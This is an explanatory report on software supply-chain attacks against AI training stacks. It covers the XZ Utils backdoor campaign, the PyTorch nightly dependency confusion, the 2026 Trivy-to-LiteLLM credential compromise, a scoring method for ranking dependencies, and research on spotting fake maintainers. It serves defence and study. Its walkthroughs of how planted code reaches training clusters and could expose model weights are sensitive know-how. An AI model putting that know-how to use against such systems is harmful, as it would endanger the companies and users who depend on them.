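# Long-term infiltration of open-source dependencies, from XZ Utils to PyTorch nightly builds

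## What AI training software is built from, and who can change it

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker changes a component that a company already trusts, and the company downloads and installs the changed version on its own machines. This risk matters to AI companies because their training software depends on hundreds of open-source packages. Anyone may read and reuse the source code of these packages, and outsiders may propose changes to it. Many of the people who can change the code have never worked for the companies that run it.

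A dependency is software that another program needs to build or run. It is indirect (or transitive) if the program needs it only because another dependency does. Each open-source project has one or more maintainers, who have the right to accept changes and publish releases.

Between 2021 and 2024, in a patient campaign of more than two years, an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" became a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package common on Linux systems, and hid a backdoor in it. In December 2022 someone uploaded a fake version of a PyTorch dependency to a public server, and for five days people on Linux who installed PyTorch's nightly builds (automatic daily builds of unreleased code) could receive it. Unlike the XZ Utils campaign, the PyTorch attack was quick and opportunistic.

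### The layers of a training stack

A model's training stack is all the software used to train it, including the tools that build and test that software. The table lists, from top to bottom, a typical stack for a model trained on Linux machines with NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

| Layer | What it does | Source code | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | Sets the data, the model's design and the schedule | Usually closed | The company's engineers |
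| Training framework, such as Megatron-LM | Spreads the work over many GPUs | Often open | Its maintainers, and engineers who keep a private copy |
| PyTorch and the Triton compiler | PyTorch supplies the mathematics of neural networks; Triton turns Python-like code into fast GPU code | Open | The maintainers of each project |
| Python packages, such as filelock and jinja2 | Small general jobs, such as locking files or filling in templates | Open | The maintainers of each package |
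| GPU libraries, such as cuDNN and NCCL | Fast arithmetic, and traffic between GPUs | Mixed: cuDNN closed, NCCL open | NVIDIA |
| GPU driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Partly open | NVIDIA |
| System libraries, such as liblzma | Shared functions, such as compression | Mostly open | Their maintainers, and the Linux distributions that repackage them |
| Operating system | Runs everything above | Open, for Linux | Kernel maintainers and the distribution |

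A single line in the training script can pull in most of the software in the middle of this table. The版本 of PyTorch released on 28 October 2026 depends directly on seven general-purpose Python packages, Triton, and a set of NVIDIA libraries, according to its package page, *torch 2.15.0* (2026). The page lists exact versions for the CUDA toolkit (NVIDIA's basic GPU software), cuDNN and NCCL, but only minimum versions for sympy and networkx, and no version for filelock or jinja2. Unless the user specifies otherwise, a fresh installation will normally take the newest filelock available, so the same command can install different code on different days. These requirements also change between PyTorch releases. Version 2.6.0 required exactly sympy 1.13.1, while 2.15.0 accepts 1.13.3 or later.

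NVIDIA publishes the source code of its GPU driver's kernel modules, the parts that run inside the core of the operating system. The installer picks these open modules by default, and GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later require them. The rest of the driver is the same whichever modules the user picks, and TechSpot noted in 2024 that it was still closed. Anyone can inspect the published source, but most users don't build the modules themselves and instead run a version that NVIDIA has already compiled into machine code, which people cannot easily read.

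The compression library liblzma, part of XZ Utils, sits near the bottom of the stack and doesn't appear in training scripts. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) explains that on Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, the program that accepts remote logins loaded a system library called libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. The login program on many servers therefore loaded liblzma too.

A package's position in the stack also affects what planted code (malicious code in a package its users trust) can do. Code in a library runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. For a Python package, these are usually the permissions of the engineer or automated job doing the training, which may well include reading the training data and writing the finished model. Code in a kernel module can control the whole machine.

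### From a maintainer's change to an installed machine

PyTorch's main package, torch, makes a good example of the route that code takes to a user, because much of the route is public.

Someone who wants to change PyTorch first opens an issue describing the problem. A maintainer must mark the issue "actionable" before the person sends a pull request (a proposed change to the code), or the project closes the request automatically. The package page lists seven current maintainers and credits hundreds of contributors, so far more people can propose changes than can accept them. The process is weakest against someone who already has the right to accept changes. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for protecting software between author and user, describes how a SushiSwap contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to themself. Requiring a second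 person to approve each change could have caught it.

Accepted changes go into a repository, which stores the project's code and its history. Whoever controls the repository's server can insert changes that no reviewer saw. An attacker added two malicious changes to the programming language PHP this way, through the project's own server.

A build system, an automated service often called CI/CD, tests source code and turns it into installable files. People who control its settings can change those files without changing the source code. PyTorch provides a harmless example. Its official build adds torch's requirement for Triton through a setting outside the code. *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton*, a Red Hat bug report, describes how the company built torch itself and got a package without that requirement. The engineer took some time to find out why. The SolarWinds attackers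 exploited the same freedom by putting an implant on the company's build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build.

A **release archive** is the packaged file that a project publishes for others to build or install, and it can differ from the public source. The XZ Utils archive contained a malicious build script that was not in the public repository. PyTorch publishes version 2.15.0 as 28 compiled files, one for each supported pairing of Python build and platform. The file for ordinary Linux servers is more than 500 megabytes, and nobody checks a compiled file of that size by reading it.

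**Package index.** An index is a server from which users download packages by name, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The index operator can change what it serves, and so can anyone who holds a project's publishing credential (a password, key or token). In the Codecov case, SLSA's example for this step, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded directly. Anyone who runs a mirror (a copy of an index) can also change what users download from it. A researcher once ran mirrors of several popular indexes and could have used them to serve malicious packages.

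**Installation.** Python packages are usually installed with pip. Pip's *Secure installs* warns that, by default, pip does not check for remote tampering and that installing a package can run arbitrary code from it. The user's settings determine which indexes pip consults, so an administrator who edits those settings can change what a whole company installs.

Users can restrict what this last step installs by pinning dependencies and checking their hashes. Pinning fixes a dependency at one exact version. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which in practice changes if anyone alters the file. Pinning alone still relies on the server to send the right file, as pip's *Repeatable Installs* points out, whereas checking a hash protects even against a compromise of PyPI. Neither helps if the file was already malicious when the user recorded its version and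 hash, so a company that pinned the backdoored XZ release would have kept installing the backdoor.

Each dependency goes through all of these steps too, with different people holding the rights. According to SLSA, if an attacker compromises the build of a library that a program loads at run time, the attacker's code runs inside that program even though the program's developers did nothing wrong.

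### Three ways in

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) summarises one well-known list of these attacks, by Ohm and colleagues in 2020, as covering dependency confusion, maintainer compromise, exploitation of build systems and typosquatting (giving a malicious package a name that resembles a popular one). Sorting attacks by how the attacker comes to supply the code is more useful for judging footholds, meaning access that an attacker can return to and extend later.

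In a maintainer takeover, the attacker gains a maintainer's rights by earning or manufacturing trust, as happened at XZ Utils. The attack is hard to catch with technical checks because the attacker really has those rights. The SLSA framework classes an authorised person who makes an unauthorised change as an insider threat, and its version 1.0 did not cover threats to source code.

Account takeover means stealing the credentials of a real maintainer or build system and using them to publish software. Zahan and colleagues found in 2022 that lapsed web domains in maintainers' email addresses signal a higher risk on npm, a result that *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites. Whoever buys such a domain can receive the maintainer's email, including password-reset messages.

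An attacker can use dependency confusion without any rights over the real project. The attacker registers the name of a private or third-party package on a public index, and installers download the attacker's package instead of the real one. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found npm packages that targeted private package names used by IBM and by the Indian delivery company Swiggy. The PyTorch compromise used the same method.

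| | Maintainer takeover | Account takeover | Dependency confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Months or years of useful work | However long it takes to steal one credential, which can be very short | Minutes, once the attacker knows a usable name |
| Access gained | Source, build settings and releases, until someone removes the maintainer | Whatever the credential allows, until it expires or its owner cancels it | Only machines that install the impostor |
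| Visibility | Low: the planted change sits among real contributions | Medium: the release carries a trusted name, but the real owner may notice it | High for anyone who checks the public index, though users may not look |

These are only tendencies, since a stolen credential that nobody cancels could outlast a maintainer takeover, and an attacker can use any of the routes to get passwords that open others. The table also leaves out the genuine maintainer who deliberately harms their own users. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, an npm package with more than 600,000 weekly downloads, added code that corrupted files on computers in Russia and Belarus to protest the invasion of Ukraine.

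*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that, among 16,223 malicious packages labelled by what triggers them, 99.7% acted during installation or download. Monitoring installations might therefore help defenders detect such packages, but the collection includes only those that somebody caught, so it probably undercounts patient attackers. Neither of the main cases fits the pattern. PyTorch found that its impostor package ran only when a program imported it, and the XZ backdoor waited for hidden commands at the start of a remote login.

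### Why an attacker might start before the weights exist

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and they encode what it can do. Someone who copies them gets the trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. In November 2026 Fireworks, a company that helps developers run and train open models, disclosed that attackers had accessed some customers' weights, datasets and billing data, according to InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Fireworks was still investigating.

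RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including compromising outside code that a company builds into its own. This route stands out because an attacker can start before a future model's weights exist, since much of the software that will produce them already does. During training, the machines running that software hold the weights in memory, and the training job regularly saves copies to disk. Code planted early enough could already be in place when the first copy appears, even if the company had tightened its outer defences in the meantime. RAND also states that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced intruders, often working for states) go undiscovered for years, but that claim is about such intruders in general and doesn't establish how long a malicious dependency survives.

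An intruder who gains access early might also benefit before training ends. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) looks at the methods and design knowledge that make models better, which are spread across source code, documents and experimental systems. An intruder on a researcher's machine could collect some of this immediately.

Companies update packages and rebuild machines, and either may remove planted code long before a valuable model exists. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, and copying that much data is easier to notice. Neither the XZ backdoor nor the PyTorch impostor package shows any sign of having been aimed at model weights. The XZ backdoor would have given access to Linux servers of every kind. The PyTorch impostor could upload only files under 100 kilobytes, which is enough for a password or a key but far too small for a frontier model.

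## Listing the dependencies of a training run and ranking them by risk

To keep planted code out of a training run, a company first has to list the software the run uses. Its engineers choose some packages by name, and the installer adds the rest. The list also has to include the tools that build and check the software and the tools on the engineers' machines, because planted code in any of them can steal credentials or change what the company installs later.

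### Making the list

One workable order starts with the packages that the training script imports and moves outwards.

1. Python packages. A resolver, the part of an installer that chooses versions, reads the requirements of each package the engineers named, then the requirements of those packages, and so on until no new names appear. Tools such as uv and pip-compile can save the result in a lock file, with the exact version and hash of every package. The common shortcut, the command "pip freeze", doesn't produce a lock file, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out, because it writes down versions without hashes. The resolver should run on the same kind of machine as the training job, since torch needs NVIDIA's libraries on a Linux server but not on a Mac.

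2. System libraries. Training jobs often run in containers, which bundle a program with the system files it needs. The package manager inside the container image can print what the image holds. A project's own documentation is a poorer guide: the link from the remote-login program to liblzma came from a patch that Linux distributions added, according to *Wolves in the Repository* (2025). Containers also share the kernel and GPU driver of the machine underneath, so those need entries of their own. XZ code turns up there too. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, list the Linux kernel, the squashfs file system and the package installers dpkg and rpm among the components that include it.

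3. Build scripts and compilers. These may leave no trace in the finished image, but the build files and build logs show which ones ran.

4. Build-system actions. On GitHub, many projects assemble their builds from "actions", reusable steps that other people publish. The workflow files in each repository name the actions and their versions.

5. Security scanners and test services. Companies tend to think of these as protection and leave them off the list, but a scanner is also outside code, and it often runs next to the credentials that publish the company's software.

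6. Developers' own tools, such as code editors, editor plugins and AI coding assistants. Each may install Python packages of its own, outside any project's lock file.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of this kind. The US Department of Commerce set out its minimum contents in 2021: the supplier, name, version and other identifiers of each component, which components depend on which, who made the SBOM and when. An SBOM is mainly useful after a malicious version is reported, because a company with one for every image can find the affected images in a single search, without logging in to each machine.

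SBOM tools usually work from a finished image or a lock file, so they cover the Python packages and system libraries but miss most of the scanners, actions and editor plugins. They can also miss a library that someone has copied into another package's compiled file. Even an accurate SBOM gives no warning about a component that nobody yet suspects. In March 2024, it would have listed the backdoored XZ release under its correct name and version. SBOMs don't normally include how many people maintain a component or which credentials it can read, so a company has to add both before it can rank its dependencies by risk.

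The size of the dependency tree varies with the framework, its optional features and the surrounding tools, so each company has to count its own. Counting the packages that depend on a single project shows how much can rest on a small one. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, cites a 2025 study by Lins, Mayrhofer and Roland, which found that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend directly or indirectly on the XZ libraries. According to *Wolves in the Repository*, a single developer managed that project, and around ten people were active on its chat channel. In *LiteLLM Hack*, the AI research company FutureSearch counted 2,337 PyPI packages that directly require LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call models from many providers through one interface. That count leaves out indirect dependants, so the real figure is higher and the count isn't comparable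 with the one for XZ.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

A training run doesn't need LiteLLM for its arithmetic, but the package may still be in the environment because other tools can install it as a dependency. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists several such tools, including MLflow, which many teams use to track their training experiments.

The attack on LiteLLM began in a different project, Trivy, a free scanner made by Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026 an attacker exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow in Trivy and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement was incomplete and some stolen credentials still worked, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

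On 19 March the attacker used that remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one version of the code to another, so build systems that had used the same tag for years now received new code. Roughly the first half of the 204-line malicious script searched for secrets and sent them away, and the rest ran the real scan, so the user saw the expected results.

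LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. According to the security company Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon*, the command that installed Trivy set no version, so the build took the newest one. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives two further causes. All the steps of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it only needed to read code.

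Someone uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release in the public repository. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's proxy server module and ran only if a program loaded that module. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so any Python program in the same environment triggered the malware, whether or not it used LiteLLM.

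The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and configuration files. If it found a token for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a cluster of machines, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and start a privileged container on each machine. If this had succeeded on a training cluster, one engineer's forgotten package would have given the attacker access to the machines that hold the weights.

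A bug in the malicious LiteLLM release led to its discovery. Its ".pth" file started a second Python process, which processed the same file and started a third, until a machine at FutureSearch ran out of resources and crashed. An engineer there traced the crash to LiteLLM. FutureSearch used LiteLLM in its own product, but *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that this copy had arrived as an indirect dependency of a plugin in Cursor, a code editor. A list of the product's own packages would have included LiteLLM but missed the copy that caused the crash.

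Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its higher download count is consistent with the longer window. LiteLLM tells users to check every installation made up to 16:00 UTC that day, which is the sensible cutoff for searching logs. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many users were affected, because automated build systems can download the same package many times a day.

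PyPI estimated from the normal rate of installation that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack fetched the latest version automatically. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Many of their developers probably had lock files, but a library's lock file protects the people who work on the library, not those who install it. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

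### What investigators have confirmed, and what they estimate

The malicious Trivy and LiteLLM releases are beyond dispute, since both projects have acknowledged and removed them, but the connection between them is slightly less certain. PyPI states that the LiteLLM uploads followed the exposure of a publishing token through Trivy, and Dholakia and Jaff call this their current understanding. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) notes that nobody has published the build job that ran the malicious scanner, the token it took, or the login record that would tie that token to the upload. Still, the order of events and the shared credentials make this explanation very likely.

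The evidence for the number of victims is much weaker. In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK (2026) announced that the LiteLLM incident had potentially affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 software pipelines. It reconstructed these figures from material it linked to the attackers, and warned that an organisation's presence in the data doesn't prove a breach. Its "high confidence" label means that the data clearly came from an organisation's systems, not that anyone used the credentials.

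SOCRadar, another security company, then examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 95% of them appeared in the data before 24 March. The malicious LiteLLM versions did not exist before that date. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, eighteen minutes after the malicious Trivy build came out. Most of the exposure therefore seems to come from Trivy, and headlines that attribute all 2,500 cases to LiteLLM are probably wrong. SOCRadar also describes the 434,000 items as captured files, so the figure is not a count of separate pipelines.

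CloudSEK found no evidence of the secrets circulating on criminal markets, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*, but SOCRadar saw a broker advertising them on Telegram. At least one organisation seems to have suffered a serious breach. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account and copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

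For a company with a training stack, the route an attack takes matters more than the number of exposures. Trivy, a security scanner, would have appeared on LiteLLM's dependency list only if someone had thought to include scanners, and an unranked list would have given it no more prominence than a templating package.

### Ranking by privilege, maintainers and updates

A malicious change to a dependency does harm if an attacker succeeds in making it, the changed version reaches the company's machines, and the code can access something valuable there. One simple way to rank dependencies is to score each one from 1 to 3 on each condition and multiply the scores.

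| Score | What the code can reach | Who maintains it | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No credentials and no training data | Several established people who review each other's changes | Someone approves each new version |
| 2 | The files and credentials of one engineer or one training job | A small team | Through an intermediary, such as a Linux distribution, that chooses the version |
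| 3 | A whole machine, or keys for publishing software | One person, or a team that recently lost control of its credentials | The newest release, automatically |

Here is the method applied to five dependencies, each in a particular setting. The scores are judgements, and another reviewer could reasonably set some of them a point higher or lower.

| Dependency and setting | Reach | Maintainers | Updates | Product |
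|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy in LiteLLM's build system, mid-March 2026 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| liblzma on a Linux server, 2021 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| LiteLLM, unpinned, on an engineer's machine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| filelock, unpinned, in a training job | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| torch, pinned by hash, in a training job | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Trivy gets the top score for maintainers despite having a company behind it, because the team had disclosed a theft of credentials on 1 March. Its first place in the table does not prove that the method predicts attacks, since anyone scoring it now knows what happened. LiteLLM could have reduced the scanner's score to 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 by pinning its version and running it without access to the publishing keys or any other secret. LiteLLM has since begun to separate its scans from its releases and to pin its build tools.

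filelock scores the same as torch for reach, although it does a trivial job, because both run with the permissions of the training process. A company whose main worry is the theft of weights may want to give everything in that process a 3, which would raise both products by half and leave torch far below filelock.

The maintainer score is the easiest to get wrong. In 2021 XZ Utils had one maintainer and scored 3. Once Jia Tan gained the right to accept changes, the project had two. A reviewer who only counted maintainers would have lowered the score to 2, and the product of the scores from 18 to 12, just as the danger rose. A new maintainer should therefore not lower the score until the reviewer has some reason to trust that person.

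Two packages can also have the same product, as LiteLLM and filelock do. Popularity can help break ties, because an attacker gets more from a widely used package. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) measures the importance of a Debian package partly by whether Debian marks it as essential, and suggests download statistics and counts of dependent packages for npm. By that standard LiteLLM is a prime target, with 114 million downloads in the 30 days to early December 2026, according to pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026). It also changes fast, and each automatic update is another chance to receive a bad release. The first clean release after the attack was version 1.83.0, on 30 March, and by 5 December the project had reached 1.108.26.

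Multiplying the scores only ranks the dependencies. A score of 3 doesn't mean three times the danger of a 1, and a product of 18 isn't a probability. Companies can also score a package before they adopt it. Lins and colleagues suggest setting criteria for which open-source libraries a project may use, but point out that someone then has to write any rejected component from scratch.

### The chance that at least one package goes bad

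Even a small risk per package adds up over a long list. Suppose each package has a probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* packages get through the year safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 packages and an assumed *p* of 0.1%, this comes to 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26% a year. With 100 packages it is about 10%.

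The 0.1% is illustrative. If the true figure were 0.01%, the result for 300 packages would be about 3%, and if it were 1%, about 95%. Counts of detected attacks can't establish the true rate. Using a single rate for every package is also unrealistic, because LiteLLM, with its enormous audience and frequent releases, surely attracts more attackers than an obscure package that hasn't changed in years.

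The assumption that packages are compromised independently is also wrong. The same Trivy compromise led to malicious releases of LiteLLM and of telnyx, a communications company's Python package. PyPI describes a general pattern in which malware on one developer's machine steals publishing tokens, which the attacker uses to plant more malware in other packages. One person may also maintain several packages, so a single stolen password can give an attacker access to all of them.

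If each package's own risk stays the same, shared weaknesses make a compromise less likely in any given year but larger when it happens. Suppose the same 300 packages, each with a 0.1% annual risk, form 30 groups of ten, and an attacker who gets into one package always gets into the other nine in its group. The chance of any compromise in a year drops from 26% to about 3%, because there are now only 30 separate chances for one to occur, but each compromise turns ten packages malicious at once. The expected number of compromised packages is 0.3 a year in both cases. Real packages lie somewhere between these two cases, and a stolen credential can also suddenly raise the risk to projects that had looked safe.

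The formula gives the chance that a package on the list is compromised, which is higher than the chance that the company installs the compromised version. For example, a team that had LiteLLM on its list but installed nothing on 24 March 2026 did not lose its credentials in that attack.

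## How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils, and how to judge a handover

Lasse Collin was the sole maintainer of XZ Utils in 2021. He had designed its file format with others' help between 2005 and 2008, and he maintained the project in his spare time. The attacker known as Jia Tan won his trust mostly through useful work, while a few accounts that were probably fake complained that Collin was too slow. Open-source projects often change maintainers, and this is usually good when a keen newcomer takes over from a tired maintainer. Companies that depend on these projects need a way to tell which handovers to examine more closely.

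### The campaign in dated steps

Most of the dates below come from the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Day 0 is the day Jia Tan sent the first patch, a proposed change, to the project's mailing list.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | 0 | Jia Tan sends a first patch, a file of settings for text editors |
| 7 February 2022 | 101 | Collin merges the first change under Jia Tan's address |
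| 22 June 2022 | 236 | "Jigar Kumar" sends the last of the pressure emails |
| 29 June 2022 | 243 | Collin describes Jia Tan as nearly a co-maintainer |
| 30 November 2022 | 397 | Bug reports start going to Jia Tan as well as Collin |
| 30 December 2022 | 427 | Jia Tan puts changes straight into the repository, so has commit access by now |
| 18 March 2023 | 505 | Jia Tan builds a first release, version 5.4.2 |
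| 19 January 2024 | 812 | Jia Tan moves the project's website to GitHub and gains control of it |
| 24 February 2024 | 848 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, the first malicious release |
| 28 March 2024 | 881 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, privately reports the backdoor |

The preparation started before the first XZ patch. Jia Tan's GitHub account dates from January 2021, nine months earlier, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky. Jia Tan went on to write more than 500 patches for several projects, which made the account look like that of an ordinary, busy volunteer. The second patch to XZ seemed to fix a problem with reproducible builds, which let outsiders check that a published file matches its source.

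The pressure began in late April 2022, when "Jigar Kumar" complained on the mailing list that a patch by Jia Tan had not been merged, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May a second account, "Dennis Ens", asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness. He said Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role, since his own resources were too limited.

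Kumar became blunter on 7 June: "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues. He also reminded the list that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later Ens turned this admission against him, expressing sympathy, telling him to know his limits, and suggesting that he give either the C version or the Java version to someone else. On 22 June Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" A week after that, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change was under way.

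The complaints probably hurried Collin's decision to give Jia Tan a bigger role, which Jia Tan's useful work had already made attractive. The *Timeline* concludes that the pressure worked, but the pressure may have mattered less than this suggests. Collin first mentioned a bigger role on 19 May, when Kumar had sent only two of the six messages that Securelist lists. By then Jia Tan had spent more than six months sending patches and reviewing other people's code.

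Jia Tan then gained more control in small steps, each of which looked like help with a chore. Jia Tan began receiving the project's bug reports, and so would be among the first to hear if users noticed something odd. In March 2023 Jia Tan also changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed input, to receive its reports on XZ. Jia Tan gained control of the website last, five weeks before the attack. Collin kept the main domain, tukaani.org, and used it to take the site back after the discovery.

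Sources disagree about some of these steps. *Wolves in the Repository* dates Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, but according to the *Timeline*, Collin built another release in January 2023 and Jia Tan built their first in March. The two sources also differ on whether Jia Tan created or joined the project's GitHub organisation (the shared account that owns the repository).

Jia Tan had commit access for about 421 of the campaign's 848 days and spent nearly all of that time on real maintenance. A rule that newcomers must contribute for a year before getting any rights would not have stopped this attacker, who contributed for fourteen months before getting commit access and then waited another fourteen. *Wolves in the Repository* classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than source code, so the work was less demanding than it sounds.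 Jia Tan replaced the project's translation process with their own translations, in so many languages that they probably used automatic tools.

After the malicious release, the attacker still had to get Linux distributions to adopt it. Jia Tan started emailing a Fedora packager on 27 February 2024. On 25 March, an account named "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to take the newer malicious version, 5.6.1. The account had contributed one piece of code to XZ in June 2023 and then disappeared. Two more unknown accounts supported the request the next day. When a Debian contributor asked whether this was the right way to update the package, one of the accounts replied that people should stop debating policy and fix the problem. Debian updated the package on 27 March, the day before Freund's report.

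The attacker was also close to gaining a role in a larger project, the Linux kernel. On 20 March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the kernel's XZ code. According to the *Timeline*, there is no sign that Collin acted in bad faith.

### What is known about the people behind it

Nobody has publicly tied Jia Tan to a real person, organisation or government. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses in the pressure campaign had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Securelist found similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens. Their names suggest three different parts of the world, which Securelist suspects was meant to hide coordination. The only public clue to Jia Tan's location is a Singapore IP address belonging to a commercial VPN, which doesn't reveal where its user was.

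Securelist offers three explanations. A small team may have run the whole campaign, one person may have been behind all the accounts, or Jia Tan may have been an honest volunteer whom a team manipulated in early 2024. The third explanation would account for the unusual hours at which Jia Tan committed the malicious code, and Kumar and Ens may then have been ordinary impatient users. But one of the first two seems much more likely, because the third requires two unrelated strangers to have pushed for the same handover, from addresses with no other history, and then to have left the mailing list for good.

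In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that more than one person wrote as Jia Tan. They used a clustering algorithm to group the account's GitHub posts by features such as sentence length, punctuation, vocabulary and tone. The posts separated most cleanly into two groups. One style was common in early 2023, another took over from the middle of that year, and the first returned when the backdoor was added.

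The result is consistent with a team whose members took turns using the account, but it is weak evidence. A clustering algorithm will divide any set of texts into as many groups as the user requests, and one person may well write differently when announcing a release than when answering an angry bug report. Running the same method on several accounts known to have a single author would show how often it mistakes one writer for two. Welsh and colleagues note that Jia Tan had sometimes submitted harmless code at odd hours too, so the unusual commit hours are also weak evidence.

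People often suspect a government because the operation was so patient. Securelist compares its method with that of the SolarWinds attack but doesn't name a culprit. Not knowing who was responsible matters in practice because the same people may be running other identities in other projects. Soon after the XZ disclosure, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, reported similar approaches to other projects and said that XZ was probably not an isolated case.

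### Which warning signs were visible at the time

Suspicious behaviour is easy to find once the culprit is known. The table therefore separates what an attentive outsider could have noticed at the time from what became suspicious only later. It also gives the innocent explanation that the outsider would have had to rule out.

| Sign | When an outsider could have seen it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
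| Strangers demand a new maintainer | April to June 2022 | Users do get impatient with slow projects |
| Their addresses appear nowhere else | 2022, for anyone who searched | Some people keep a separate address for mailing lists |
| Jia Tan merges their own changes without review | December 2022 | The project has nobody else to review them |
| Jia Tan receives the bug reports | November 2022 to March 2023 | The person doing the work should get them |
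| Jia Tan turns off one feature during automated tests | July 2023 | The feature may really clash with the test tool |
| Strangers urge Debian to update quickly | March 2024 | The new version fixed an annoying error |
| Hans Jansen's code helps the backdoor | After the discovery | It made the library slightly faster |
| The malicious commits came at odd hours | After the discovery | People sometimes work at odd hours |

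Most of the signs were public at the time, but each was weak. *Wolves in the Repository* warns that a contributor who learns fast and gives a project a lot of time looks the same whether honest or not. Eight new people joined the mailing list during the phase that included the pressure campaign, on top of 29 earlier participants, and six of the eight were active only then. Their arrival could have meant simply that a quiet project was becoming active again.

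The most useful sign was that people with no record in the project were asking for someone else to get power over it. Anyone could have checked this in a few minutes by searching the mailing list's archive for each address. An empty result would have given Collin a good reason to ignore the deadline they were trying to set for him. It would not have proved anything about Jia Tan, since real users with no history on the list also write in to complain.

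### Searching for false contributors in the data

Some researchers have asked whether software could automatically identify a contributor like Jia Tan. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected public records from XZ Utils and 19 comparable projects, all packages that the Linux service manager systemd uses directly or indirectly. Nealon put the records into a graph database, which stores people, changes and projects as linked points, and then wrote two queries based on what was already known about Jia Tan.

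The first query looked for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining a project. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 had merged at least one of their own without review. Nealon kept the 19 who had done so within 24 months of their first contribution, then removed long-standing contributors and a few odd cases. The four people left included Jia Tan, who had made 24 such merges, the first after ten months. As far as Nealon could tell, the other three were honest.

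The second query flagged people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits but had been active for less than 20% of its life. After a filter for long-standing contributors, four people remained here too. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of the commits over 12.5% of the project's history, and the other three were again false alarms.

| | People flagged | False alarms | Also flagged by the other query |
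|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed merges soon after joining | 4 | 3 | Jia Tan and one honest maintainer |
| Large share of commits in a short time | 4 | 3 | The same two people |

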